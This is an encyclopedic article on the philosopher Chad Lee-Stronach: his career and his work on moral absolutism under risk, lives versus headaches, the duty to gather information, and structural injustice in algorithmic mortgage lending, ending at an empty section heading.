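# Chad Lee-Stronach: career and work on moral risk, algorithmic decisions and legal proof

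## His career and the problem his doctorate took up

Chad Lee-Stronach is a moral and political philosopher at Northeastern University in Boston. He studies how people and institutions should act, and what they may believe, when they know only probabilities, as happens in medicine, lending and the courts. In his early papers, he defends strict moral theories against the charge that they break down when outcomes are uncertain. In later papers, he writes about the use of statistics as evidence in court and about decision-making algorithms, where he and the philosopher Annette Zimmermann argue for caution.

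### Education and posts

According to the *Chad Lee-Stronach Curriculum Vitae* (2025), Lee-Stronach took two bachelor's degrees at the University of Wollongong in Australia in 2011, one in law and the other in economics, philosophy and French. He completed a master's degree in analytic philosophy at the University of Barcelona in 2012, with a thesis entitled "Authority and Transparency".

He wrote his doctorate at the Australian National University (ANU). In ANU's profile *Chad Lee-Stronach* he recalls that he never got to explore risky decisions in any depth as a student of law and economics, and that he joined the School of Philosophy's work on "ethics and risk" when it became a major focus there. He set out to give moral philosophy "conceptual tools more traditionally found in economics". The philosopher Seth Lazar led the school's work on risk, and an earlier *Curriculum Vitae* (2021)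 lists Lee-Stronach as research assistant on Lazar's successful 2016 application to the Australian Research Council, worth A$375,000. Lazar also chaired his doctoral committee, whose other members were Alan Hájek, Christian Barry and Philip Pettit. The thesis, *Morality Under Risk*, is dated December 2018. It passed without revisions, and ANU conferred the degree in July 2019. During his doctorate he also spent six weeks at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, visited the University of Toronto and won two ANU teaching awards.

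From January to August 2019 he stayed on in the School of Philosophy as an associate lecturer, a postdoctoral post. Lazar was by then leading a much larger project, Humanising Machine Intelligence. ANU announced it as a collaboration between philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists to design AI systems around "Australian values", with more than A$1.5 million a year from the university for at least three years. Lazar said at the launch that the phrase did not presuppose a single national set of values, since Australians disagree about morality, and that he wanted the values in AI systems to have democratic legitimacy. By 2023 the project had more than 40 members and a new director, the computer scientist Lexing Xie, according to UT Austin's *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023). Lee-Stronach's documented role was as a research assistant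 on the 2018 grant application. Neither version of his CV ties the 2019 lectureship to the project, so calling him a member would be a guess.

In September 2019 he moved to California for a year as an interdisciplinary postdoctoral fellow. He lists the position jointly under Stanford University's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society and Apple University, Apple's in-house training programme. In its advertisement for the fellowships, *Postdoctoral Fellow*, Stanford promised to match each interdisciplinary fellow with a research centre outside philosophy and invited applicants interested in AI, computer science or biomedical ethics. Before leaving, he told ANU that he would study the ethics of "statistical and automated decision-making".

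Northeastern appointed him as a tenure-track assistant professor in August 2020. He has since held a faculty fellowship at its Humanities Center (2022–23), a joint fellowship at Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics and its Center for Research on Computation and Society (2023–24), and a visiting fellowship back at ANU (July to December 2025). He was still an assistant professor in November 2025, and there is no sign that he changed posts in 2026.

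### Teaching, policy and work in progress

At Northeastern, Lee-Stronach has most often taught Technology and Human Values, which he gave seven times between 2021 and 2025. He was also an investigator on a $299,375 grant that the US National Science Foundation approved in July 2022 for a summer programme to train doctoral students in the ethics of AI and data. His colleague Ronald Sandler was the principal investigator. Northeastern University's *Summer Training Program to Expand the AI and Data Ethics Research Community* describes the students as already having a background in ethics. The programme was meant to give them a command of the subject, prepare them for interdisciplinary work with effects outside universities, and build a community of researchers. The first cohort had twelve graduate students, according to Northeastern University's *Announcing the Inaugural Cohort for our NSF-Funded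 Summer Program*. Lee-Stronach taught the material on privacy in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Northeastern Global News (2023) reported that the federal money was enough for three years and that the organisers planned to look for other backers after that. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has since awarded $400,000 to two of his colleagues, Katie Creel and John Basl, to support the programme and a new summer field school, according to Daily Nous' *Two Substantial AI-Related Grants for Northeastern University Philosophers* (2025). Northeastern University's *AI and Data Ethics Summer Training Program* lists the 2026 edition as running from 1 June to 31 July.

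His CV lists one talk to a government body. In April 2024 he presented "What (If Anything) Is Algorithmic Justice?" to the US Digital Service, a technology unit in the Executive Office of the President.

Several of his recent talks present work that had not appeared in print when he updated his CV in November 2025. He gave "The Anatomy of Privacy" at Stanford, Harvard and Syracuse in 2023 and 2024. An earlier paper, "Why Privacy Matters", was under review at the end of 2021 and is not among his publications. "Authority and Power" (2025) is on a topic he has worked on since his master's thesis. He presented "Reproving Utilitarianism" in Greifswald, Princeton and elsewhere between 2023 and 2025.

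More is public about "The Tragedy of the Conventions", joint work with his Northeastern colleague Rory Smead. They use evolutionary game theory, which models how patterns of behaviour spread or die out in a population, to study problems that people can solve only by changing several things at once. Their example is climate action, where progress in energy depends on progress in transport, farming and consumer habits. According to ANU's abstract, these linked systems can settle into a stable state in which some domains succeed and others stay stuck. Conditional agreements ("we will switch if you do") can help, but only under special conditions. Domains that start with too little cooperation stay trapped, committed participants drop away before the rest join in, and setting up the agreement requires the kind of coordination it is supposed to produce.

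His published work comes to six articles and one book chapter.

| Date | Title | Journal or book | Co-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | "Moral Priorities Under Risk" | *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* 48 | none |
| March 2019 | "Axiological Absolutism and Risk" | *Noûs* 53 | Seth Lazar |
| January 2020 | "The Problem of Ignorance" | *Ethics* 130 | none |
| April 2021 | "Morality, Uncertainty" | *Philosophical Quarterly* 71 | none |
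| January 2022 | "Proceed with Caution" | *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* 52 | Annette Zimmermann |
| May 2024 | "Liberalism and Automated Injustice" (chapter) | *Research Handbook on Liberalism*, ed. Duncan Ivison | none |
| December 2024 | "Just Probabilities" | *Noûs* 58 | none |

The CV misprints the volume number of "Moral Priorities Under Risk" as 46. "Just Probabilities" was available well before its issue date. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics announced it in the first days of January 2024 (*New Article by Chad Lee-Stronach*, 2024).

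He developed the oldest articles in the table alongside his thesis. One chapter is nearly identical to "Moral Priorities Under Risk", and another takes up a question that he and Lazar left open in "Axiological Absolutism and Risk".

### The Problem of Risk

*Morality Under Risk* begins with the risks of ordinary acts, such as injuring a pedestrian while driving to work or unknowingly supporting a wrongful practice by buying a product. People are never completely certain what their acts will lead to, yet few moral theories offer systematic guidance on which risks a person may take. Lee-Stronach addresses only this uncertainty about facts and sets aside the question of what to do when one is unsure which moral theory is true.

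Economists and decision theorists have a standard tool for such choices. The expected value of an act is the value of each of its possible outcomes multiplied by that outcome's probability, then added up:

EV = (p₁ × v₁) + (p₂ × v₂) + … + (pₙ × vₙ)

Suppose a treatment has a 92% chance of curing a patient, valued at +20, and an 8% chance of harming them, valued at −100. Its expected value is 0.92 × 20 − 0.08 × 100, or 10.4. If doing nothing is worth 0, a doctor who maximises expected value will treat the patient. The numbers represent whatever matters according to the doctor's moral theory, so the method does not by itself commit anyone to a view about what is good.

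Lee-Stronach uses expected value in ethics because he thinks intuition is a poor guide to risk. Psychologists have found that people give small probabilities too much weight and make mistakes when they combine probabilities. He compares moral philosophers to early mapmakers, who guessed distances until trigonometry let them chart ground they could not easily judge by eye. Informal standards do little better in his view, because calling a risk "reasonable" or "acceptable" often just repeats that one may take it. Calculating expected value at least shows which probability or value makes the difference between two risky acts, and so where two people's assessments of them differ.

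Moral absolutism, the view that some acts or trade-offs are wrong however much good they would do, fits badly with this method. The usual examples, which Lee-Stronach takes from the philosopher Michael Huemer, are Immanuel Kant on breaking promises, Elizabeth Anscombe on knowingly punishing the innocent and Robert Nozick on violating people's rights against coercion. The difficulty lies in putting a number on a forbidden act. If harming a patient counts as −100, or any other finite figure, enough cures elsewhere will outweigh it, so the prohibition is not absolute. If it counts as minus infinity, the slightest chance of harm makes the expected value of a treatment minus infinity too, and the doctor can never prescribe anything that carries a risk.

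Nozick himself raised a version of this difficulty for theories of natural rights in 1974, and many critics followed. In 1989 Shelly Kagan put it as a choice among three bad options: a moral constraint must apply to all risks, to none, or to those above some arbitrary line. Lee-Stronach uses the name "the Problem of Risk" for the general objection that absolutist theories cannot give an acceptable account of what to do when outcomes are uncertain. Critics have extended the objection from strict prohibitions to theories of rights and to most of deontology, the family of views on which some acts are wrong for reasons other than their results. If they are right, a large part of moral philosophy is useless in practice.

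Lee-Stronach spends most time on the version in Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether the skier means to kill. Lee-Stronach explains the argument with a less dramatic case, adapted from an earlier paper of Jackson's. A doctor in an emergency ward must give a patient who needs urgent treatment either drug A or drug B. One will cure her and the other will harm her, depending on a fact about her body that the doctor does not know. The doctor is an absolutist who believes it is always wrong to harm a patient. This principle would settle the choice if the doctor knew which drug was which. Without that knowledge, the doctor needs a further rule that connects the prohibition to probabilities,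 and Jackson and Smith considered three.

Positive Probability forbids any act that has some chance of causing the forbidden harm. Here it rules out both drug A and drug B, though the doctor must give one of them. In everyday life it rules out nearly everything, since almost any act could hurt somebody. Philosophers call this the Paralysis Problem.

Certainty forbids an act only when the act is sure to cause the harm, so it hardly ever applies. It permits the doctor to give either drug, even with strong evidence that the drug is the wrong one. It would also permit a person to point a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger and pull the trigger, because the shot might not go off.

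The remaining option is a compromise, Threshold, which forbids an act when the chance of harm reaches some limit. It handles a single patient well, but it can produce conflicting requirements when a second patient arrives with the same symptoms. Suppose the limit is 10% and the doctor has good enough evidence about each patient to bring the risk of harm down to 8%. Each treatment falls under the limit, so the doctor ought to treat each patient. But if the two risks are independent, the chance that both patients escape harm is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 84.6%. The chance that at least one is harmed is therefore about 15.4%, which is over the limit, so Threshold forbids treating both.

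With safer drugs, the contradiction still arises, but it takes more patients. If each patient faces a 1% risk, the combined risk stays under 10% for ten patients and exceeds it at the eleventh. This arithmetic assumes that patients' reactions are independent. If the two patients were sure to react alike, and the doctor gave them the same drug, the chance of harming anyone would stay at 8%. But most doctors' patients don't all react alike, and over a career the combined risk will exceed almost any limit below certainty. Jackson and Smith called the result an "especially implausible kind of moral dilemma" and rejected Threshold. They concluded that absolutism cannot guide anyone through risky cases, but offered this as a conjecture because they had not examined every possible rule.

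An obvious reply is that nobody has a right to have the doctor keep the *total* risk low. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defended Threshold this way in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008). On their account, duties are based on the rights of individuals. Each patient has a right not to face a risk above the limit, and the doctor respects both rights. No one person faces the combined 15.4% risk, so nobody can complain of it.

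Lee-Stronach grants that this works if the doctor owes a duty to each particular patient. But many people would describe the duty more broadly, as a duty not to harm anyone, whoever that turns out to be, and then the 15.4% is the relevant figure. The defence also requires that groups never have rights of their own, which is a large assumption to accept for the sake of a decision rule. His deeper objection is that Aboodi, Borer and Enoch adjust what an absolutist cares about, when the problem comes from how the theory compares options. He then proves that Jackson and Smith's conjecture is correct for theories that forbid an act no matter what the alternatives are, and argues that few moral theories, if any, have that form.

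## One life against any number of headaches

Many moral philosophers hold that one should save a life rather than spare any number of other people a mild, short headache. They give life lexical priority over headaches, meaning that any amount of the higher value outweighs every amount of the lower one. The term comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match. The principle is clear when a rescue is sure to work, but rescues often fail, and the principle alone does not settle how to compare a 50% chance of saving someone, or a one-in-a-million chance, with certain relief for a crowd.

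Michael Huemer argued in 2010 that believers in lexical priority have no acceptable way to handle risk. Lee-Stronach sorts the objections of Huemer and other critics into three. First, if a death counts as infinitely bad, a drug with a 30% chance of killing the patient and a drug with a 1% chance have the same expected value, minus infinity, so a doctor may give either. Second, if any chance of saving a life takes priority over headaches, nobody may drive to a pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, since the drive might kill a pedestrian. Third, if people may ignore chances below some limit, the contradictions that Jackson and Smith found in Threshold return, because risks that are each small enough to ignore can add up to a risk that is too large to ignore.

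### Lives first

In "Moral Priorities Under Risk" (2018), Lee-Stronach gives up infinite values. His example is an official who must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, which would please passengers but might kill pedestrians. The official gives each possible outcome two finite scores, one for safety and one for passengers' pleasure, and works out the expected value of each separately. He chooses the option with the higher expected safety and considers pleasure only if the options tie on safety. This method can rank two options even when both put lives at risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that pedestrians will be careless, and that carelessness would reduce safety by 1,000 units at the higher limit and 2 units at the present one. The expected losses are 50 and 0.1, so the official keeps the present limit.

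But exact ties almost never happen, so in practice headaches would hardly ever matter. If one treatment has a 50.0001% chance of saving a patient, and another has a 50% chance and would also cure a billion headaches, the first takes priority because of a one-in-a-million difference in the odds. It would do so however many headaches the second could cure.

Lee-Stronach replies that decision-makers should ignore very improbable possibilities. The right threshold for ignoring them is the one that would do best for safety as a standing policy, with pleasure again only breaking ties. It depends on the stakes, the time available and the quality of the evidence. An official who took every dubious conspiracy theory seriously would protect the public less well than one who did not. He states the threshold in odds, so that the official ignores a possibility if it is far less likely than the likeliest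 one, say by more than 99 to 1. In his example, a higher speed limit makes pedestrians so alert that the chance of carelessness falls to 0.1%, for an expected loss of 1. The present speed limit leaves a 45% chance of carelessness and an expected loss of 0.9, so without the threshold the official would have to keep it. But the odds against carelessness under the higher speed limit are 999 to 1, so the official ignores that possibility, the expected loss falls to 0, and the official should raise the speed limit. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, groups this proposal with seven other works in which ignoring small chances lets absolutist theories give guidance about risk.

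Lee-Stronach concedes that his defence depends on the limits of human minds. An agent who could weigh tiny chances without effort would have no reason to ignore them. The defence also suits small chances better than small differences between large ones. In the case of the two treatments, success and failure are both likely, so neither is ignored and the one-in-a-million difference still decides the choice. But the advice changes if the doctor divides up the possibilities differently: both treatments would work (50%), neither would (49.9999%), or only the slightly better one would (0.0001%). The last possibility is then small enough to ignore, so the billion headaches decide the choice.

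In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith adopts the two-score method, but this dependence is his main criticism of it. In his example, a friend has a headache, and the only painkillers are in a pile of 10 million identical pills, ten of which are poisonous. If one may ignore chances below one in 5 million, the one-in-a-million chance of handing over a poisonous pill still counts, so the friend must put up with the headache. But the chance of handing over any particular poisonous pill is only one in 10 million. Someone who lists the ten poisonous pills separately may therefore ignore each of them and hand over a pill. Someone who lists all 10 million pills separately has nothing left to consider, since every outcome falls below the limit.

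A limit stated in odds prevents that collapse, because the most likely possibility always stays in, but the advice still depends on how the possibilities are divided. With a limit of 5 million to 1, the poison counts if the ten poisonous pills form one possibility, at about a million to 1. It is ignored if they form ten possibilities set against "a painkiller", at about 10 million to 1 each. It counts again if every painkiller is listed separately too, since all the pills are then equally likely.

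Lee-Stronach anticipated part of this problem. The official in his example may find carelessness on weekdays unlikely enough to ignore, and carelessness at weekends too, but not carelessness at some point in the week. Lee-Stronach answers that a moral theory has to specify whether the risks that matter are those to particular groups, such as children out at weekends, or the risk that anyone at all will die. This is a fair answer about pedestrians, but it does not help with the pills, because on any plausible moral theory it doesn't matter which of the poisonous pills kills the friend. The objection succeeds against the odds limit as it stands, but does not affect the ranking of lives above headaches.

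Martin Smith also points out that Lee-Stronach removes improbable possibilities before the calculation begins, so later evidence cannot restore them. Yet a possibility with a probability of 0.01% rises to 1% once one learns that a rival with a probability of 99% is false. Smith instead proposes ignoring outcomes that would be abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short, sober drive to the pharmacy would need one, such as tampering with the brakes. Drawing a poisonous pill from a pile that contains some would not, however finely one divides the possibilities. A drawback of this proposal is that it permits the drive but forbids giving someone a pill from a pile with a single poisonous one in it, even if the chance of a death is the same.

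### A ceiling on headaches

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) answer the critics with orthodox expected utility theory, which gives each outcome a single finite score. They assign each further headache cured a little less value than the one before, so that the total approaches a limit and never reaches the value of a life.

Suppose saving a life is worth 100 and curing n headaches is worth 10 × n/(n + 1,000). Curing a thousand headaches is then worth 5, curing nine thousand is worth 9, and curing any number is worth less than 10, so saving a life for certain is always better. A 5% chance of saving a life is worth 5, which is less than the value of curing more than a thousand headaches, but a chance of 10% or more is better than curing any number. Small chances of saving a life don't have to be ignored, because they already count for little.

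That 10% depends only on the ratio between the ceiling and the value of a life, which the claim that life comes first does not determine. In his thesis, Lee-Stronach sets the ceiling equal to the value of a life, at 10 units each. On those figures, enough headaches can outweigh any rescue that might fail, even one with a 99% chance of success. Some believers in lexical priority will think this concedes too much.

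A harder problem arises when the choice recurs. Suppose that twenty times over, someone can either take a 5% chance of saving a different stranger or cure 9,000 headaches. Curing the headaches is better in each choice taken alone, by 9 to 5. But across all twenty choices, the rescue attempts are worth 100, while curing 180,000 headaches is worth just under 10. (If all twenty attempts concern the same stranger, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%, so the attempts are still worth far more than the cures.) Someone who judges each act alone will therefore, on average, give up one life to cure headaches.

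The 2019 paper left open whether acts should be morally evaluated one at a time or in sequences, and Lee-Stronach takes up the question in the third chapter of his thesis. If every act is judged alone, the value of a gift depends on whether the donor gives it all at once or in instalments. On the illustrative figures, a donation that cures 1,000 headaches at once does 5 units of good, but ten instalments that cure 100 headaches each do about 9 in total, though the same people get the same relief. Judging everything together is no better, because today's aspirin would be worth less due to headaches that the donor cured years ago, or that other people cured centuries ago.

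He considers Lazar's suggestion that repeatedly favouring the same headache sufferers disrespects the person the donor keeps passing over. This would explain why earlier gifts matter, but it would not limit how much headaches can count together, because each headache's contribution to wellbeing stays constant. He therefore turns to Alex Voorhoeve's principle that we should add up people's claims to help only if they are close enough in strength to the claims they compete with. Nobody could justify to a dying person putting other people's headaches first, so there is a limit to how much headaches can count when they compete with a life.

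Lee-Stronach extends the principle over time by grouping acts that decide between competing claims. He imagines a donor who has given $1,000 to cure headaches instead of to a malaria charity with a 1% chance of saving someone, and who then receives another $1,000. If the same person is still at risk, the donor must count the headaches already cured. Curing more headaches then adds so little value that the donor should give to the malaria charity. If a different person is now at risk, the donor starts the count again.

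He offers this as a sketch, and it does not help the twenty strangers. If each is a new person, and the money for each choice arrives separately, their claims do not compete and the headaches take priority all twenty times. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's defence of Threshold has a similar limit. Lee-Stronach pointed out that it works if the doctor owes a duty to each particular patient, but not if the duty is to avoid harming anyone, whoever that turns out to be. Someone who believes in a matching duty to save people, whoever they turn out to be, could raise the same objection to his proposal.

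The ceiling does solve a puzzle for Voorhoeve about harms of middling severity. Lee-Stronach argues that when each option has a single score, no number of headaches can outweigh a thousand migraines if those migraines outweigh a life. This blocks the tempting argument that enough headaches outweigh a life because they outweigh a thousand migraines, which in turn outweigh a life. But headaches have this ceiling only when a life is at stake. When the options include only headaches and migraines, enough headaches may outweigh the migraines, and adding a life to the options can reverse that ranking even though neither ailment has changed.

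### Forbidden acts

Absolutists also prohibit certain kinds of act, such as harming a patient. Lee-Stronach distinguishes option absolutism, which forbids some acts whatever the alternatives, from relational absolutism, which forbids acts because of how they compare with the alternatives.

To prove that option absolutism fails, Lee-Stronach imagines a theory of this kind that forbids drug C because it is too dangerous, although it might cure the patient. The only other drug, D, is certain to kill her. However her body responds, C leaves her no worse off than D, and it may save her, so the decision-theoretic principle of dominance requires the doctor to give C. The theory still forbids C, because its ban doesn't depend on the alternatives. An option absolutist can reply that the doctor does wrong either way. Lee-Stronach finds this implausible, since there is no reason to give D and C is the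 patient's only chance of survival.

A relational theory avoids this problem because it can forbid whichever available act does worst in expectation by the theory's own standards. It then forbids C when a safer drug is available and permits C when the only alternative is D. The permitted act can still count as wrongful. Lee-Stronach imagines someone forced to play Russian roulette on a victim with either five bullets or six. Either act would be grounds for shame and perhaps compensation, but the person ought to choose five bullets.

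He argues that Kant, Anscombe and Nozick all fit the relational pattern. The evidence for Anscombe is weaker than the evidence for Kant, who wrote that when grounds of obligation conflict, the stronger one prevails. Lee-Stronach relies on Anscombe's view that bombing Nagasaki was murder partly because President Truman disregarded Japan's wish to negotiate, whereas careful attacks on military targets need not be murder even if they are sure to kill some civilians. Her judgement about military targets may instead reflect the distinction between intending deaths and only foreseeing them, which requires no comparison of options.

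Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* (2021) added a second result against option absolutism and qualified his own defence. In his example, a society can secure its happiness by taking a small risk every week that a child will live in torture. An option absolutist who permits each week's risk will eventually have permitted a total risk that the theory forbids. Jackson and Smith had raised this problem for a fixed limit on probability. Lee-Stronach extends it to any fixed limit on riskiness, whether riskiness is measured by the expected harm, its spread or something else.

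However, comparing alternatives is not enough to preserve the prohibition on torturing a child. If a relational theory maximises expected value, and each person's happiness adds the same amount however many others are happy, then enough happiness will outweigh the torture. To keep the prohibition, the theory can rank options by wrongdoing first and use happiness only to break ties, or it can cap the value of happiness. These are the two methods from the headache cases, and Lee-Stronach proves that each can satisfy all his conditions for adequate guidance.

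However, the conditions are easy to meet. One requires only that some risky acts be permissible, and a theory can meet it even if the slightest difference in the chance of wrongdoing overrides any amount of good. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that ranking wrongdoing first has this effect. His proof establishes that absolutists can be consistent about risk, but showing that their advice is attractive would take a further argument.

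To justify this, Lee-Stronach appeals to what he calls moral inseparability: the value of one feature of an act can depend on its other features. Happiness that a society buys by torturing a child has little or no value, much as Kant held that happiness is good only on condition of a good will. This is a reason to rank avoiding wrongdoing first, but a weaker reason to put a ceiling on the value of doing good. Martin Smith objects that a ceiling values people's wellbeing unequally, since the millionth headache cured counts for far less than the first. Lee-Stronach explains the ceiling by saying that conflict with a more important duty partly cancels the value of doing good. But if the conflict cancels a fixed share of the value of each headache cured, even nine-tenths, the remainder still adds up without limit. A ceiling requires the cancelled share to grow with the number of people helped,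 and he does not explain why it should.

That objection therefore stands, and Barrington argues that the difficulty is more general because two views are inconsistent, given modest further assumptions. The first is that an important good is better than any amount of a trivial one. The second is that, in comparing two outcomes, one may ignore people whom the choice does not affect.

### The duty to find out

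People can often improve their chances of acting rightly by gathering information first. Holly Smith argued in 2014 that duty-based theories cannot require them to do so. Lee-Stronach replied to her in "The Problem of Ignorance" (2020). In a thesis chapter on the same argument, he uses another medical case. A doctor can give drug A, which will cure the patient if her body is receptive and will otherwise add to her pain, or drug B, which relieves pain but does not cure her. A free and harmless test would indicate whether the patient is receptive. He assumes that, on any adequate moral theory, the doctor should run the test.

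Holly Smith considers two possible sources for such a duty. A freestanding duty to investigate would apply however costly or unreliable the information was, so it would often be a poor guide. The duty might instead derive from the doctor's other duties, in which case it would apply only if the doctor believed that testing would do more to fulfil them. But the test creates a new duty, to give whichever drug the result supports, and on her account nobody gains moral credit by fulfilling a duty they created. Otherwise people would have to take on ever heavier duties just to fulfil them, and someone who promised to look after a friend's goldfish should have promised to look after the friend's children. The best the doctor can do, then, is breach no duty, and since that is also possible without the test, testing is optional.

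Lee-Stronach accepts for the sake of argument that a fulfilled duty scores 0 and a breached one −1, but he rejects the assumption that only outright beliefs matter. A doctor with no settled belief can still be about 50% confident that the patient is receptive, and either drug then has an expected score of −0.5. If the test is 99% accurate, a doctor who follows its result has an expected score of −0.01. The test is therefore worth 0.49, which decision theorists call its value of information, even though no outcome scores above 0. A test that did more than 0.49 units of harm would not be worth running. If the evidence is too thin for an exact figure and the doctor's confidence ranges from 40% to 60%, testing first is still better than choosing a drug without the test.

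This answers Holly Smith's argument when the doctor is in doubt, but it answers less fully her concern about people who hold false beliefs. A doctor who is wrongly 99.9% sure that the patient is receptive would still be about 91% sure after a negative result, and would give drug A regardless. The test therefore has no value by that doctor's own estimate, so there is no duty to run it.

The reply also assumes that breaches of duty have magnitudes that can be multiplied by probabilities. Sergio Tenenbaum doubts this. If lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, it is far from obvious that a 10% risk of telling a lie is a tenth as disrespectful as a lie. Lee-Stronach answers that nobody has proved duties incompatible with every version of expected value theory, but he accepts that more work is needed on how well the two fit together.

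## A mortgage algorithm and the case for caution

In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022) argue that a mortgage lender with good software may know an applicant's chance of default quite precisely and still treat that applicant unjustly. The article, which first appeared online in July 2021, targets systems that predict a score from past data.

In their example, an American company wants to maximise its profits from lending. The law forbids it to base decisions on attributes such as race and gender, but it may consider the risk of default. The company estimates that risk with a machine-learning system, which finds patterns in past lending data. The estimates are accurate, and applicants with the same risk get the same answer whatever their race or gender. The company therefore seems to obey the Like Cases Maxim, the principle that decision-makers must treat relevantly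 similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Philosophers widely regard the maxim as a minimum condition of procedural justice, which concerns how an institution reaches its decisions rather than what each person receives.

One applicant is a single mother who cannot find affordable, reliable childcare near her home or work. This has left gaps in her employment, and the gender pay gap lowered her earnings when she had steady work. Her actual risk of default is high, say 15%. A second applicant has the same risk but has suffered no comparable disadvantage. The system makes the same decision for both. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach object that the cases differ because the mother's risk results from structural injustice, the disadvantage that social rules and practices keep imposing on some groups.

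They set out the causes in a diagram, with arrows running from structural injustice to both the details on an application, such as a postcode or a gap in employment, and the applicant's real credit risk. The model uses the details to predict that risk, but nothing in it represents the injustice. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder. It influences both a predictor and the thing predicted, which helps explain why they go together. A postcode may predict default because the same history of discrimination shaped both the district and its residents' finances. The postcode would stop predicting default if the injustice ended, but until then the predictions stay accurate, and refusing loans because of them helps the injustice last.

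The example shows that equal risks can have unequal causes, but it does not show that the lender, rather than the state, should respond to them. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that changing laws and institutions may often be better than changing algorithms. They still think private lenders have a duty to avoid arbitrary treatment, because lenders help shape social structures and because racial discrimination in lending has disadvantaged generations of borrowers.

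### Hiding race and gender

A common response to unfair algorithms is to keep race and gender out of the data. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach have three objections to this. The first is that other data can act as proxies for race and gender, and some proxies are hard to spot. Redlining, the practice of refusing loans in Black and other marginalised neighbourhoods, left districts with a lot of pavement and few trees, and they are still hotter than others. A model might use a neighbourhood's average temperature to predict default. It would then put residents of the same districts at a disadvantage again, even though the data didn't include their race.

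Even without proxies, neutral rules would preserve the status quo, because applicants do not start from equal positions. A policy of ignoring race also implies that the injustice people live with is not real, which Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach consider a harm in itself. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, report earlier research at a selective American university, where removing race data from an admissions ranking algorithm made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit.

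Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach give most weight to their third objection, that hiding race and gender makes the effect of injustice invisible. A lender that does not record race cannot easily tell how much race affects its decisions. The lender could collect the data for audits and keep it out of individual decisions. An audit would reveal a pattern across thousands of loans, but the officer handling the mother's application would still not learn why her risk is high. Recording her gender would not tell the officer about the childcare either, so putting the protected attributes back into the data is not enough.

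### Measuring similarity

Computer scientists have proposed many formal measures of fairness. Some require equal approval rates for different groups, and others require equal error rates. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Fairness Through Awareness* that equal approval rates can coexist with blatant unfairness to individuals. A lender could approve the right number of minority applicants but deliberately choose those least likely to repay, so that their defaults seem to justify refusing the group later.

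Dwork and colleagues proposed a formal version of the Like Cases Maxim instead. Somebody first assigns each pair of applicants, x and y, a distance d between 0 and 1, where 0 means that they are alike for the purpose of the decision. The system then gives every applicant a probability of approval, subject to this condition:

|P(approve x) − P(approve y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. If one has a 70% chance, the other's must be between 60% and 80%.

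The result then depends on what the distances measure. If they reflect only credit risk, the mother and the second applicant are 0 apart, and the condition requires the equal treatment that Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call unjust. If the distances also reflect disadvantage, and the two are 0.3 apart, the mother's chance may be up to 30 percentage points higher. But it need not be higher, because the condition only sets a maximum. A lender that gave everybody the same chance would satisfy it. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach therefore overstate the condition when they describe it as making differences in outcome equivalent to differences between people. It includes the duty to treat like cases alike, but the mother's complaint depends on a duty to treat different cases differently, which the condition omits.

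Dwork and colleagues did not claim to know the right distances, and they called justifying them one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expected a regulator to impose the distances or a civil rights organisation to propose them, and the public to be free to debate them. Both sides therefore agree that somebody has to choose the distances. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach add that this choice is moral and political, and that a list of protected attributes cannot settle it.

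Scoring each disadvantage separately and adding up the scores can give the wrong prediction for people who face more than one. Suppose that 80% of white men have paid work, compared with 70% of white women and 70% of Black men. Subtracting both ten-point gaps from 80% gives a prediction of 60% for Black women, but the real figure could be 75%. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach draw on the philosopher Katharine Jenkins to explain why. Black women may face more economic pressure to take paid work than white women, and employers may consider them, but not Black men, suitable for domestic service. A lender could correct this error by treating Black women as a separate group. But a loan refusal may still do more damage to a Black woman than to a white woman in a similar position, because it combines with decisions that other institutions make about her.

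### The duty of caution

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call their own standard Wide Procedural Justice. It requires decision-makers to judge similarity in light of structural injustice and to treat algorithmic outputs with caution. They call the failure to be cautious doxastic (belief-related) negligence, which means forming a belief about what treatment someone merits solely from an algorithm's output. A loan officer who reads "high risk" and immediately concludes that the bank should refuse the loan is negligent, even if refusal is the right decision.

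The officer should first ask what the options are. Besides approving or refusing the loan, the bank might offer a different rate or conditions, and social services might be able to help. The officer should then ask how much is at stake for each applicant, and whether injustice would make a refusal worse for one than for another. If the officer is reasonably certain that injustice makes an applicant relevantly different from someone with the same score, the applicant should get a more lenient rate.

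Finally, the officer may have biases or too little information to believe anything yet. An officer who cannot tell how far injustice has held an applicant back should suspend judgement, follow a blanket rule that gives such applicants the benefit of the doubt, and look for more information, much as a doctor should run a useful test before choosing a drug. The search has drawbacks, such as a loss of privacy, which the officer must weigh against the value of the information.

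If structural injustice affects nearly every decision, officers who follow this advice might never finish deliberating. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that procedural injustice on a massive scale is far worse than inefficiency. They also think that the biases of people who jump to conclusions are more likely to fit existing injustice than to oppose it. A critic may answer that delay also helps preserve the status quo. They respond that one can suspend belief and still act. For example, a bank can approve more loans for disadvantaged groups or treat its refusals as highly revisable.

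The blanket rule prevents paralysis, but it leaves the officer with less to do. If officers are often unsure, the rule will decide many cases, and a programmer could write it into the software. The remark about bias is also a problem for a theory that relies on human judgement, because people whose first impressions favour the status quo may well return to it after deliberating.

### Arbitrary decisions

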